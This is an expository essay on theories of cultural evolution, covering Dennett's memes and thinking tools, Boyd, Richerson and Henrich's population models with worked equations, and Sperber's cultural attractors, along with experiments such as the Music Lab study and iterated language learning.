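Dennett later called his four creatures "cartoons" and described some cases in between. In one, a rat that feels sick once after eating a new food avoids that food from then on. The rat relies on smell and is easy to trick, though it seems to have thought ahead. Dennett suggested that the earliest Popperian creatures ranked their options by quick feelings of this kind, and that people still do, as when a scholar drops a hypothesis because it "smacks of teleology". He also admitted that he had explained too little about how evolution got from one kind of creature to the next.

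That gap matters because *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that Dennett denies a divine designer for natural things but accepts a human designer with foresight for artificial ones. He answers with the tower, which explains human foresight as the testing of candidates in a model that genes, experience and culture have filled, with nothing miraculous about it. But this answer works only if each level of the tower can grow out of the one below, and Dennett has given only a sketch of how that happens.

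### Words before understanding

In "The Cultural Evolution of Words and Other Thinking Tools" (2009), Dennett compares words to Java applets, small programs that a web browser could download and run. The same applet ran on many makes of computer because each had a *virtual machine*, software that makes different hardware respond to the same instructions in the same way. He thinks learning a language installs something like a virtual machine in a child's brain. Every brain is wired differently, but people who share a language can set off fairly predictable processes in each other's brains without knowing anything about neurons. LSE's (2013) summary of one of his lectures applies the idea to thinking tools in general, as "cultural software".

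In his 1994 lecture, Dennett asked his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head. Most people can picture this as soon as they read the sentence, and they can keep giving themselves similar instructions. A laboratory chimpanzee is familiar with men, ropes and dustbins, but Dennett said he didn't know whether she could ever combine them like that without words to prompt her. He said experiments could settle the question. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* makes the related claim that an utterance is more like a program than an axe, because people can build new instructions out of old parts.

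The analogy with Java may describe what a shared language makes possible, but it doesn't explain how a child acquires one. Engineers know how a Java virtual machine works because engineers wrote it, but nobody has a comparable account of language in the brain. Children also learn words by hearing them repeatedly, misusing them and adjusting, rather than by downloading them.

Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, imagines a mother saying "Hot!" and "Don't touch the stove!" to a child who understands none of these words but recognizes their sounds and associates them with approaching the stove and backing away. The child begins to say the words herself, whether or not they fit the situation, mixed with a good deal of nonsense. Dennett calls this habit "semi-understood self-commentary".

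He thinks the habit helps because a word she half understands can still work as a label. If you are searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key, you can tick each box you have searched so that you don't have to remember it, and the tick needs no other meaning. A familiar sound could mark a kind of situation in memory in the same way, so that the child can return to it later, compare it with others and gradually notice what they have in common. Eventually she can drop the sound and keep the label, and Dennett suggests that a concept is a label of this soundless kind. A polar bear copes with snow far better than we do, but on his view it cannot think about snow in general, because it has no label for it.

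Dennett offered all this as speculation. Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, whose work he was discussing, thought he had it backwards. In their view, people can use language because they already have a deeper ability to redescribe to themselves what they know. Dennett cited some supporting evidence from the psychologist David Premack, whose chimpanzees did better at certain puzzles after long training in a language-like system, even though the puzzles didn't involve the terms they had learned. But Premack stressed that the chimpanzees never came close to a child's command of language, and Dennett claimed only to have raised the question.

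How much people can think without language is hard to settle with human subjects. Dennett discusses Brother John, a Canadian monk whose epileptic seizures took away all his language for minutes or hours at a time. During a seizure he could still work a tape recorder and follow what was going on around him, which the psychologist Merlin Donald took as evidence of how much people can think without words. Dennett replied that Brother John had learned those skills with the help of language, and compared his case to barefoot waterskiing, which is possible for a short while after the right preparation. The reply is fair, but it would apply to nearly every adult who has ever lived, so cases like this can hardly count for or against Dennett.

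The philosopher Paweł Grabarczyk argued that if words are the best examples of memes, Dennett can't use memes to explain comprehension until he has explained what it is for a word to mean something. Dennett (2020) conceded the point ("He is right") but thought he had already provided the elements of an account of meaning. The stove story explains how a noise could become familiar and useful, but it doesn't explain as fully how the noise comes to be *about* heat.

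### Who is in charge

In his 1989 lecture, Dennett asked whether people are in charge of their memes or the other way round. He said the question had no simple answer because it assumes that people and their memes are separate. In his view, a human mind is the result of memes restructuring a brain, so there was never a finished, meme-free self that could decide which memes to let in. He called the independent mind that fights off foreign ideas "a myth".

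This put him at odds with Dawkins, who ended his 1976 chapter on memes by declaring that we alone on earth can rebel against the selfish replicators. Dennett liked the sentiment but thought it overstated, since the "we" who would rebel are partly made of memes. He also saw no sense in siding with our genes against our memes.

(He also quoted a letter in which Mozart says that musical thoughts simply come to him and that he has nothing to do with it. The philosopher Peter Kivy told him afterwards that the letter was a fake. Dennett printed it anyway, with a note to say so, on the grounds that a quotation with a life independent of its author illustrated his point rather well. It is not much use as evidence about composers.)

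Dennett replaces the independent self with a difference among memes. Those for truth, goodness and beauty are among the most entrenched, and he says that what we are as thinkers, as opposed to organisms, depends on them. Suppose a woman rejects a rumour for lack of evidence. On this view, some of the things she has learned, which she would call her standards, count against the rumour, without an inner judge that stands above all her ideas. The rejection is hers because she identifies with those standards, but not with, for example, a jingle stuck in her head.

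I think this leaves ordinary criticism intact. Few people invent long division for themselves, but anyone who has learned it can catch mistakes, including her teacher's.

People can also use the standards their culture taught them to criticize that culture. A believer whose church brought her up to be honest may leave it because she can no longer honestly say the creed. Dennett does rule out stepping outside everything one has learned and judging it all at once, but it is not clear that anyone could do that on any other theory.

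A harder worry is that the standards themselves became common because they were good at getting copied. Dennett's remark that they are entrenched doesn't help, because superstitions can be entrenched too. He has a better answer in the tower, where an inner test is worth having only if its results match the world often enough. Failed predictions, collapsed bridges and mushroom poisonings continue to correct such tests. This supports our standards for factual beliefs better than our moral or artistic ones, which may have no such correction.

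People also differ in how able they are to criticize ideas. Someone whose upbringing discouraged questions, and who rarely heard anyone disagree, has fewer ways to object. Dennett thinks people can learn to tolerate an idea they dislike long enough to test it, and can get better at this without noticing. If he is right, much of what we call an independent mind depends on practice and on what other people happened to teach.

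### Better wheels without better theories

Dennett's account implies that people can inherit and improve things they don't understand. Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. They asked French university students to make a wheel roll down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. The wheel's time depends only on how far the weights lie from the axle (which determines the moment of inertia) and where the centre of mass starts.

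The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first student in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their scores. Pay depended on a student's own results and on those of the next person in the chain. Afterward, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first.

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
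|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last try (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average understanding score (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The chains closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between the first person's wheel and the fastest possible one, which would have gone about 154 metres per hour, but participants' understanding did not change.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. Speed rose at about the same rate as before and understanding barely changed, though one might expect written theories to help a Gregorian creature a great deal. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia, 17 a theory about the centre of mass, 6 a theory that covered both, and 18 something irrelevant. Those whose theory covered only one factor did better on the part of the test about that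 factor and worse on the other part, apparently because this thinking tool narrowed their exploration to the kinds of wheel it suggested.

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, defend a rival view, that technology accumulates because people can reason about physical objects, and learning from others mainly boosts the process. The wheel experiment is compatible with this view. The students favoured arrangements that give a wheel a good start rather than placing the weights at random, and Derex and colleagues could not tell whether these hunches came from a built-in sense of physics, from experience or from school. A student who fails a prediction test may still have good hunches about what to try next. In that case, technical reasoning produces many of the good arrangements and the chain of students preserves them.

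Osiurak and other colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2021 and reported that understanding increased as the wheels improved. The original result doesn't firmly exclude this, because its margin of error allows a rise of up to a quarter of a point per person, or one point over the chain. Still, the students at the end of the original chains built wheels close to the best possible while getting more than half of the predictions wrong, which is the kind of result Dennett's account needs. But they had an advantage that most traditional cooks and boatbuilders lack, an exact score after every try.

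### Copying the useless steps

If people don't know which steps matter, copying all of them is safest. Children seem to do this to a surprising degree. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstration included poking the stick into a hole in the top, which didn't help release the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied the useless poking too. When it was transparent and they could see that the poking had no effect, they mostly left it out, but the children copied it in both cases.

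Psychologists call this *overimitation*. Copying every step looks foolish with a plastic box, but it would preserve a recipe like the fern flour described earlier, where a cook who skipped the steps she saw no point in might poison her family. The experiment doesn't show why the children did it. They may have assumed that an adult must have a reason, or have treated the poking as part of a game with rules. Either way, they would pass on useful and useless steps equally faithfully, without needing to understand them.

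### Is imitation itself something we learn?

In Dennett's story about the first drummers, people already have some tendency to imitate. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, asks where the ability to imitate comes from. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that culture supplies both what people learn from one another and many of the mental mechanisms they use to learn it. Her examples include imitation, language and mindreading (working out what other people think and want). On her account, babies acquire these mechanisms from other people, starting with fairly modest genetic advantages over other apes, such as a friendlier temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning.

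Imitation is hard because a child who sees someone raise an eyebrow has to produce a movement that she can feel but not see. Heyes thinks children learn by association to connect the sight of a movement with the feeling of making it. Adults copy a baby's expressions back to her, she sees herself in mirrors, and people around her do the same things at the same time as she does. After enough of this, seeing an action calls up the movement that produces it. Heyes uses reading as a model for how culture could build such a mechanism. Writing is too recent for us to have evolved genes for reading, yet schooling gives most people a fast, automatic skill that feels innate.

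Heyes and Dennett both hold that culture changes how the mind works as well as what it contains, and that language is one of culture's products. If culture needs imitation and imitation needs culture, neither could get started, so both thinkers begin with simpler kinds of social learning that other animals share. Dennett thinks crude forms of imitation, cooperation and joint attention developed together, and when asked whether our ancestors first became clever or first acquired culture, he answered that it was both.

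Dennett and Heyes differ over what genes contribute. In 1994 Dennett reported, with apparent approval, evidence that children have a genetic head start with ideas such as ownership and being alive, and perhaps a built-in module for thinking about other people's beliefs. When the right words arrive, he wrote, they find "homes already partially built for them". Heyes thinks children learn to read minds much as they learn to read print, by being taught. The two views predict different things about children who have had unusually little or much of the relevant experience. If Heyes is right, a child who has had little chance to connect the sight of an action with the feel of doing it should imitate it poorly, even if her genes are normal and she has often seen it done.

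## Population models: cultural selection without exact copying

Children imitate imperfectly, and adults often garble what they pass on. Dennett recognized that this was a problem for the idea of memes. In his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, he worried that ideas mutate too often, that they blend in the mind, and that people change them on purpose. Dennett was one of the chief supporters of memetics, but Robert Aunger, in his *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the subject, calls Dennett's argument perhaps the best-developed case against memetics becoming a science.

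Other researchers had been modelling cultural change since the 1970s without assuming faithful copying. The best known are Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who set out their models in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. They agree with Dennett that good designs can build up in a culture without anyone planning them, but they don't think this requires anything resembling a gene.

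### Population thinking

Dennett compared Darwin's idea to a universal acid, which no container can hold, because he thought nobody could confine explanation by natural selection to biology. In *Memes: Universal Acid or a Better Mousetrap?* (2000), Boyd and Richerson replied that memeticists were far too fascinated by natural selection and neglected another of Darwin's advances, population thinking, which is the better mousetrap of their title.

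Population thinkers treat a culture as a group of people who each know somewhat different things, and ask which everyday events change the mixture. One woman learns a recipe from her aunt, her neighbour forgets it, and a third cook moves away and takes it with her. A modeller adds up such events to work out what the village will be cooking in fifty years. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, compare this approach with the work of Charles Lyell, the geologist whose book Darwin read on the *Beagle*. Lyell explained mountains and valleys by slow, ordinary causes that we can still observe, and McElreath and Henrich consider that principle in some ways as central to Darwinism as natural selection.

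This approach does not require culture to come in separate pieces. Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect what they do, which covers a half-remembered proverb as well as a telephone number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) uses tools to show how this approach differs from memetics. Selection can explain a tool's design if tools meet the three conditions set out earlier, and heredity requires only that later tools resemble earlier ones. Memeticists also claim that the tools, or the ideas behind them, copy themselves much as genes do. According to the entry, few researchers outside memetics believe that such replicators are widespread in culture. Even Sperber, who doubts that people copy ideas closely, wrote with Nicolas Claidière in 2008 that he shared Boyd and Richerson's goal of a population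 approach.

Quantitative models sometimes reveal conditions that are easy to miss. Women who prefer small families have fewer daughters to pass the preference on to, yet the preference spread in Italy because women also learn from their friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that for small families to replace large ones, women must also be willing to adopt the preference when only a few of the people they know have it, a condition that took a quantitative model to find.

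### What people copy, and whom

Most of these models are built around *transmission biases*, which are regular tendencies to copy some items or some people more than others.

A *content bias* is a tendency to copy an item because of what it is like. An example would be copying a line because the hiss in "sake" makes it easier to hear in a noisy room. *Prestige bias* is a tendency to copy people who are successful or respected. Henrich and Boyd cite considerable laboratory and field evidence for it. It would help beginners because they can usually tell who brings home the most meat long before they can tell why. A *conformist bias* is a tendency to copy the majority at a rate higher than its share of the population.

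Only content bias fits Dennett's meme's-eye view neatly, because it is the only one of these in which an item spreads directly through its own features. Under prestige bias, an item's features can help it spread indirectly, as when a better arrow makes someone a better hunter and he attracts more imitators. But those imitators may also copy his haircut, which then spreads even though none of its features helped it, so asking what makes the haircut good at getting copied would not explain its spread.

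Items also differ in how long people keep them. Home cooks try many recipes and make most of them only once or twice. The Stanford entry describes a model by Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) in which an item can become common because people keep using it after learning it, even if they learn its rivals just as often.

The definition of conformist bias is stricter than the everyday meaning of "conformity". Suppose 60% of a village plants maize and 40% plants millet. A newcomer who copies one villager at random will plant maize 60% of the time, which on average leaves the mix of crops unchanged. She has a conformist bias only if her chance of planting maize is above 60%. Finding that people in an experiment follow majorities is therefore not enough to show conformist bias.

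Boyd and Richerson give a simple way of writing it down. Each learner observes three people. If all three agree, she does what they do. If they split two to one, a learner who picked one of them at random would side with the majority two-thirds of the time, and a conformist does so with a probability of 2/3 + D/3, where D measures the strength of the bias and runs from 0 to 1. Adding up all the possible trios gives the new share p′ from the old share p:

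p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With D = 0.3, a learner sides with a two-to-one majority about 77% of the time instead of 67%. If p = 0.6, the last term is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0144, so maize rises from 60% to 61.4% in one round and to about 83% after ten. If maize had started at 40%, it would have fallen to about 17% after ten rounds.

The last factor, 2p − 1, is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the rule favours whichever crop is already more common, whether or not it is the better one. Two villages with the same soil can therefore end up with different customs and keep them.

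### Separating selection from change in the retelling

If every retelling alters a story, one would like to know how much of the change in a stock of stories comes from people choosing which ones to tell and how much from the alterations. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, use an equation published in 1970 by George Price, who worked on genetics. Let z be anything measurable about an item, such as a story's length, and w the number of copies it leaves. Then

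(mean w) × (change in mean z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The first term on the right, the covariance of w and z, represents selection. It is positive when items with a high z leave more copies than average. The second term represents change in transmission. Here Δz is the difference in z between an item and its copies, and E means the average over all the original items, weighted so that items with many copies count for more.

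Suppose people in a village tell equal numbers of 100-word and 50-word stories. They retell each long story once and each short one three times, and every retelling loses 10% of the words.

| | Long story | Short story |
|---|---|---|
| Length (z) | 100 | 50 |
| Times retold (w) | 1 | 3 |
| Length of each retelling | 90 | 45 |

The mean length starts at 75 words. The next round has three 45-word versions for every 90-word one, so the mean falls by 18.75 words to (90 + 3 × 45) / 4 = 56.25.

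For the selection part, the average of w × z is (100 + 150) / 2 = 125, and the product of the two averages is 2 × 75 = 150, so the covariance is 125 − 150 = −25. Dividing by the mean w of 2 gives −12.5 words. For the transmission part, a long story loses 10 words in its one retelling and a short story loses 5 words in each of its three, so the average of w × Δz is (−10 − 15) / 2 = −12.5. Dividing by 2 gives −6.25 words. The two parts add up to the total drop of 18.75 words.

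So in a village where nobody repeats a story exactly, selection still accounts for two-thirds of the change. Selection and retelling can also work against each other. If people padded every story by 10% instead of trimming it, the mean length would fall only to 68.75 words, because retelling would add back 6.25 of the 12.5 words that selection removed.

The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population, including, as Henrich and Boyd mention, the hydrogen atoms in the Andromeda galaxy. It shows that selection and inexact copying can happen together, and that researchers can measure how much each contributes. It does not explain why people prefer short stories, and anyone who stopped at the covariance would be open to the charge of tautology that critics often bring against claims about cultural fitness.

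### Noisy copying, accurate inheritance

A more serious objection to doing without faithful copies is that selection can build something complicated only if each improvement lasts long enough for the next to build on it. Genetic improvements last long enough because a typical gene mutates only about once in a million copies. Sperber and two other anthropologists, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer, argued that people get ideas wrong too often for selection to preserve improvements.

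Henrich and Boyd accept the high error rate, at least for the sake of argument, and show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose there are two ideas, A and B, and learners have to infer which one a person holds from his behavior. They get it wrong 20% of the time. If 80% of the population holds A at first and each learner copies a single person, only 68% hold A after one round, because 20% of the learners who copy an A holder end up with B and 20% of those who copy a B holder end up with A. Within a few rounds the split is close to even.

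Now suppose each learner observes ten people, with the same error rate for each, and adopts whichever idea seems more common. (I split ties evenly in the calculation.) Most of her mistakes no longer matter, because she can misread two or three people and still get the majority right.

| Round | Share with idea A if learners copy one person | Share with idea A if learners follow the apparent majority of ten |
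|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 68% | 87% |
| 2 | 61% | 93% |
| 3 | 56% | 96% |

When everyone already holds A, only about 2% of the next generation end up with B, a tenth of the error rate for a single observation. A population can therefore pass on its customs quite accurately even when individuals copy poorly.

A rule that protects a common idea from errors also makes it harder for better ideas to spread, because they are rare when they first appear. Henrich and Boyd concede that only fairly strong selection can overcome this effect, whereas genes with tiny advantages can spread over millions of years. They expect selection on culture to be strong enough, since innovations often spread within decades. In their example, people with idea A are twice as successful as people with idea B, and learners prefer to copy successful people. Idea A spreads readily despite the errors and the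 conformity. The model can't be used to determine whether real advantages are usually that large.

Their paper also covers a case in which minds pull every idea towards one of a few *attractors*, or favoured forms. They find that even weak selection can then determine which form wins.

Learners don't need to follow a majority for selection to work on inexact copies. The anthropologist Francisco Gil-White (2008), in *Let the meme be (a meme)*, gives the example of a tennis club where Bob has the best serve and everybody tries to copy it. They miss by a little, in different directions. Now and then a player who is trying to serve like Bob happens on something better, and people start copying her. The club's serving improves although no two members ever have the same serve. Perfect copying would prevent this improvement because everyone would keep serving like Bob, but his skill would be lost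 if their attempts bore no relation to his serve.

Serving can improve even if most copying mistakes make it worse, perhaps because the best motion feels unnatural. The average learner serves worse than Bob, but as long as a few serve better, the next learners have someone better to imitate. Progress stops only if the mistakes are so biased towards bad serving that practically nobody beats Bob.

Gil-White accuses Dawkins, Dennett and Blackmore of keeping the word "replicator" after dropping the exactness that gave it meaning, so that it now refers to anything that evolves. He has a point about the word. But if Dennett's memes never needed to be exact copies, much of Dennett's disagreement with the modellers goes away, and they differ mainly over whether it helps to ask how a cultural item itself benefits. Gil-White thinks that only some rather specialised memes are "selfish" in Dawkins's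 sense, and that treating all memes this way leaves out most of what psychologists know about how people choose whom to learn from.

### Skill and the size of the group

In a tennis club with four members, no one may ever happen to improve on Bob's serve. Henrich used this idea in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to model why some societies lose skills.

Everyone in a group of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. The usual result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are hard to learn. Results also vary, and β measures how widely. Henrich draws them from a lopsided bell curve (a Gumbel distribution) in which large successes are rare but possible. With this curve, the best of N attempts beats the average attempt by β times the natural logarithm of N, and the next generation's average falls short of that best attempt by α −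 0.577β. Putting the gain and the loss together, the average skill changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if this is positive, which requires a group larger than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The critical size is about 83 people for a skill with α/β = 5 and about 1,670 for a harder one with α/β = 8. A group of 500 would get steadily better at the first skill and worse at the second.

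Sloppy copying can help in this model because, as Henrich and Boyd note, learners make *different* mistakes, and some of those mistakes are improvements. If the typical shortfall doubled but the variation tripled, α/β would fall by a third and a smaller group would be enough.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people and one of the simplest toolkits on record. Tasmanians no longer made bone tools or ate scaly fish, though archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones at older sites on the island. In Henrich's view, losing contact with the mainland shrank the pool of people who could learn from one another, so the hardest skills decayed.

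Dwight Read disputed this in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006). He argued that the toolkit may have been adequate for the way Tasmanians lived, and that differences among hunter-gatherers' toolkits follow the environment more than population size. In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues questioned both the evidence and the assumption that learners can find and copy the most skilled person in the whole population. Population size, N, enters Henrich's formula only because a larger group has a more skilled best member, so it hardly matters if children learn mostly from their own parents.

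The timing is also hard to interpret. Bone tools and fish bones disappear from the record only about 4,000 years ago, long after the sea had risen. A slow decay, which would fit the model, could explain this, but so could a change in diet or climate that made the tools less useful. Evidence from a single island isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Comparisons across societies have given mixed results. *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), by Michelle Kline and Boyd, compared ten island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones. Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no such link. Derex and other colleagues controlled group size in a 2013 experiment, in which groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 players built arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The larger groups lost less of what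 they had started with and improved on it more often. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it operated in Tasmania.

### Copying at random

Unlike the models so far, the *neutral model* assumes that people have no reason, good or bad, for copying one thing instead of another. In each round, every person copies somebody chosen at random, except for a small fraction who invent something new. No item has any advantage, but each item's share of the population keeps changing by chance. Among 100 people, an item with a 50% share typically gains or loses about five percentage points in a single round. Most new items vanish, but occasionally one becomes very common.

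Anyone who claims that an item spread because of its fitness should first show that this model couldn't have produced the same result. Most of the English verbs described earlier did not clearly pass that test.

First names are a good place to look for neutral change, because one name works as well as another. Matthew Hahn and Alexander Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a Mechanism for Cultural Change*, studied the most popular American baby names in each decade of the twentieth century. In every decade a few names were extremely common and a great many were rare, in about the proportions that random copying predicts. This pattern stayed nearly the same over the century, although individual names came and went and the population grew enormously.

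Parents think hard about names rather than copying them at random. But if their reasons differ enough from one family to the next, the reasons cancel out and the totals look random anyway. Several other processes can produce the same lopsided distribution, so a good fit to the neutral model is weak evidence for it.

Under random copying, a name that rose last year is no more likely than any other to rise this year. Studies that follow individual names over time have found departures from this pattern. Todd Gureckis and Robert Goldstone's *How You Named Your Child* (2009) found that early in the twentieth century a rise in an American name's popularity tended to be followed by a fall, but in recent decades rising names have tended to keep rising. Mitchell Newberry and Joshua Plotkin's *Measuring Frequency-Dependent Selection in Culture* (2022) estimated how a name's growth depends on how common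 it already is, and found the opposite of a conformist bias. Names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by an average of 1.4% a year, while names given to more than one in 100 shrank by 1.6%.

These parents were not copying at random, but neither study shows that one name is better than another. A name does well because it is rare or becoming more popular, and it loses that advantage once it is common. Fitness that depends on how many copies already exist is still fitness, but we can learn very little from it about the item being copied.

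### The same songs in eight worlds

Normally nobody can rerun history to check whether the same names, or other cultural items, would win again. The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds did this with songs in the Music Lab, a website where people could listen to unknown bands and download their music. They reported the results in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

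The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, chose from the same 48 songs. They could play a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it if they liked. About a fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measure how appealing each song was to people who didn't know what anyone else had chosen. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. Without knowing it, they belonged to one of eight separate "worlds", each of which started with no downloads and counted only its own, so the researchers had eight independent runs of the same process.

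They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, with 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a grid in random order with the download counts beside them. In the second, with 7,192, the songs appeared in a single list with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

Seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made success less predictable, since the same song could finish in quite different places in different worlds. Both effects were larger when the songs were in a ranked list. "Lockdown", by 52metro, came 26th out of 48 among people who chose independently, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five.

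The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so at the extremes a song's success did reflect its quality, and an explanation by content bias would be right. That explanation would be unreliable for the large group of songs in the middle. A fan in one world could have explained why "Lockdown" was bound to be a hit, but the same recording flopped in another.

"Best" here only means most downloaded by people who couldn't see the download counts. Downloading a free song in one sitting is also a much smaller decision than buying an album or joining a religion. The experiment left out advertising, radio and friends' recommendations, which might make success even less predictable or might give good songs more chances to be heard.

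In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested how much false popularity could affect a song's success. They let a market run for a while, then inverted the download counts so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, because people downloaded what they thought others had liked. But the best songs gradually regained their popularity, and people who saw the false counts downloaded fewer songs overall.

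## Cultural attraction: the case that minds rebuild ideas instead of copying them

In most of the population models, a learner tries to recover what somebody else knows, and her own mind mainly adds mistakes. Dan Sperber thinks her mind supplies much of the content. If people with similar minds each rebuild an idea from a few hints, their versions will look alike even though nobody copied closely.

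### Three conditions for copying

Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, set out what has to be true before we can call one thing, B, a genuine copy of another, A:

1. A helps to cause B.
2. B resembles A in the relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B gets the information that makes it resemble A from A itself.

The first two conditions can hold without the third. One person's laugh can set off another's, and the two laughs sound alike. But the second person already knew how to laugh, so the first laugh prompted her to start and gave her very little information about how to do it.

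Dennett's drumming story about the origin of music has the same weakness. He assumed only "a mere reflex" of imitation, but nobody needs to watch someone else to learn how to hit a log. Sperber could accept the story up to this point and still deny that anyone had copied anything. Copying would begin when the drummers picked up particular rhythms from one another.

Dawkins answered part of this in his introduction to Blackmore's book. He imagined a chain of children who each draw a Chinese junk from the previous child's drawing, and he expected the picture to degenerate quickly. Then he imagined children teaching one another to fold a junk out of paper. If one child folds a corner slightly crookedly, the next can see that it was meant to go to the middle and folds her own there. Dawkins concluded that children in the second chain copy the instructions rather than the product, which keeps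 small errors from building up.

Sperber replied that people can't imitate instructions because they can't see them. The child sees a fold and has to work out what the other child was trying to do, using what she already knows about squares, middles and people's intentions. In Sperber's example, people draw a five-pointed star from memory, each after seeing the previous person's drawing. They will keep producing five-pointed stars long after a meaningless scribble would have changed beyond recognition. Each person recognises the shape and draws it from what she already knew about it, so she doesn't reproduce the previous person's wobbly lines.

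If Sperber is right, an item's stability over generations is weak evidence that people copy it accurately, because they may be rebuilding it in the same form each time. He complains that memeticists offer accurate copying as the obvious explanation of stability when they still have to show that it occurs. But his argument doesn't establish how often people rebuild items, and that may vary greatly between kinds of item.

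### Attractors

Sperber uses the term *cultural attractor* for a form towards which people's versions of an idea tend to drift. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, explain the concept with the example of a child learning the word "dog". She can hear and imitate the sound but not the meaning. When somebody says "what a nice dog!" about a terrier, she has to work out that the word covers poodles but not cats.

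Colour words show how this guessing can make a meaning more stable. When a child learns "red", her colour vision makes some reds stand out, and she shifts the word's meaning towards those instead of copying the first example she heard or averaging them all. Other children see colours in much the same way, so they settle on nearly the same red, and so do speakers of other languages. No shade of indigo stands out like this, so people's ideas of "indigo" vary more unless they have something like indigo-dyed cloth to refer to.

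Henrich and Boyd's majority-following learners can preserve any idea that is already common, whereas colour vision favours particular meanings.

Claidière and colleagues do not reject selection. They treat it as one special case of attraction, and they use an invented example about the word "data" to show how the two are related. Suppose that English speakers first pronounce the word in the Latin way, "dar-ta", and that some then begin to say "day-ta", which fits English better. Each use of either pronunciation leads to further uses of both:

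| | New uses of "dar-ta" | New uses of "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each use of "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each use of "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

The two pronunciations of "data" reproduce equally well, but people who hear "dar-ta" often turn it into "day-ta", and the reverse is rare. If "day-ta" starts as one use in a thousand, its share jumps to 44% after one step and 61% after two, and eventually settles at 86%. If people never converted one pronunciation into the other, the shares would not change.

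If we count every later use as a descendant, "dar-ta" leaves 9 and "day-ta" leaves 5.1. In the Price equation, selection works against "day-ta", but change in transmission more than offsets this. In ordinary selection, by contrast, people almost never convert one form into another, and the numbers on the diagonal differ.

The scheme's generality is a drawback. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, a review of the dispute, notes that Claidière and colleagues define attraction so broadly that it covers every instance of cultural change.

 

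To call something an attractor, then, is only to say that people's versions tend towards it. Claidière and colleagues accept this and say the explanation has to come from "factors of attraction", such as colour vision, the sounds of a language or the plants that grow nearby. For example, people are especially sensitive to a direct gaze, and where custom lets painters choose which way a sitter looks, portraits have tended over time towards sitters who look straight at the viewer. But this trend could have come from painters turning each new sitter's eyes a little further to the front, or from selection, with painters taking direct-gaze portraits as models more often.

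After Dennett gave a talk in Paris in 2012, Sperber offered him a simple solution: "a meme is an attractor". *Daniel Dennett* (2013), a post on a memetics blog, reports the remark and calls it daft, because memes spread and an attractor is where they tend to end up.

### A language that nobody designed

In *iterated learning*, each person learns a behaviour by observing someone who learned it in the same way. People learn their first language this way. Kirby, Cornish and Smith reproduced the process in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008), using an invented "alien" language and 80 university students.

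The language had a word for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. A computer made up the first 27 words at random from two to four syllables each. There were four chains of ten students. The first student in a chain studied 14 of the pictures with their words, and then had to give the word for all 27, including 13 she had never seen. The next student studied her answers, again with about half of the pictures missing. None of the students guessed that they were learning from another student's answers, and they were trying to reproduce the language rather than improve it.

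The words became easier to pass on. Kirby and colleagues scored the difference between each student's words and the previous student's from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and this error fell by an average of 0.75 over a chain. Towards the end of some chains, students reproduced the whole language perfectly, including words they had not studied.

They could do this because the language had become systematic. In one chain, the fourth student used "tuge" for everything that moved horizontally and for nothing else. By the eighth student, "poi" meant anything that spiralled, and there was a different word for each bouncing shape. A student who learned these rules could name a picture she had never seen. But the language had also become much less useful, because it no longer had different words for a red square and a blue one.

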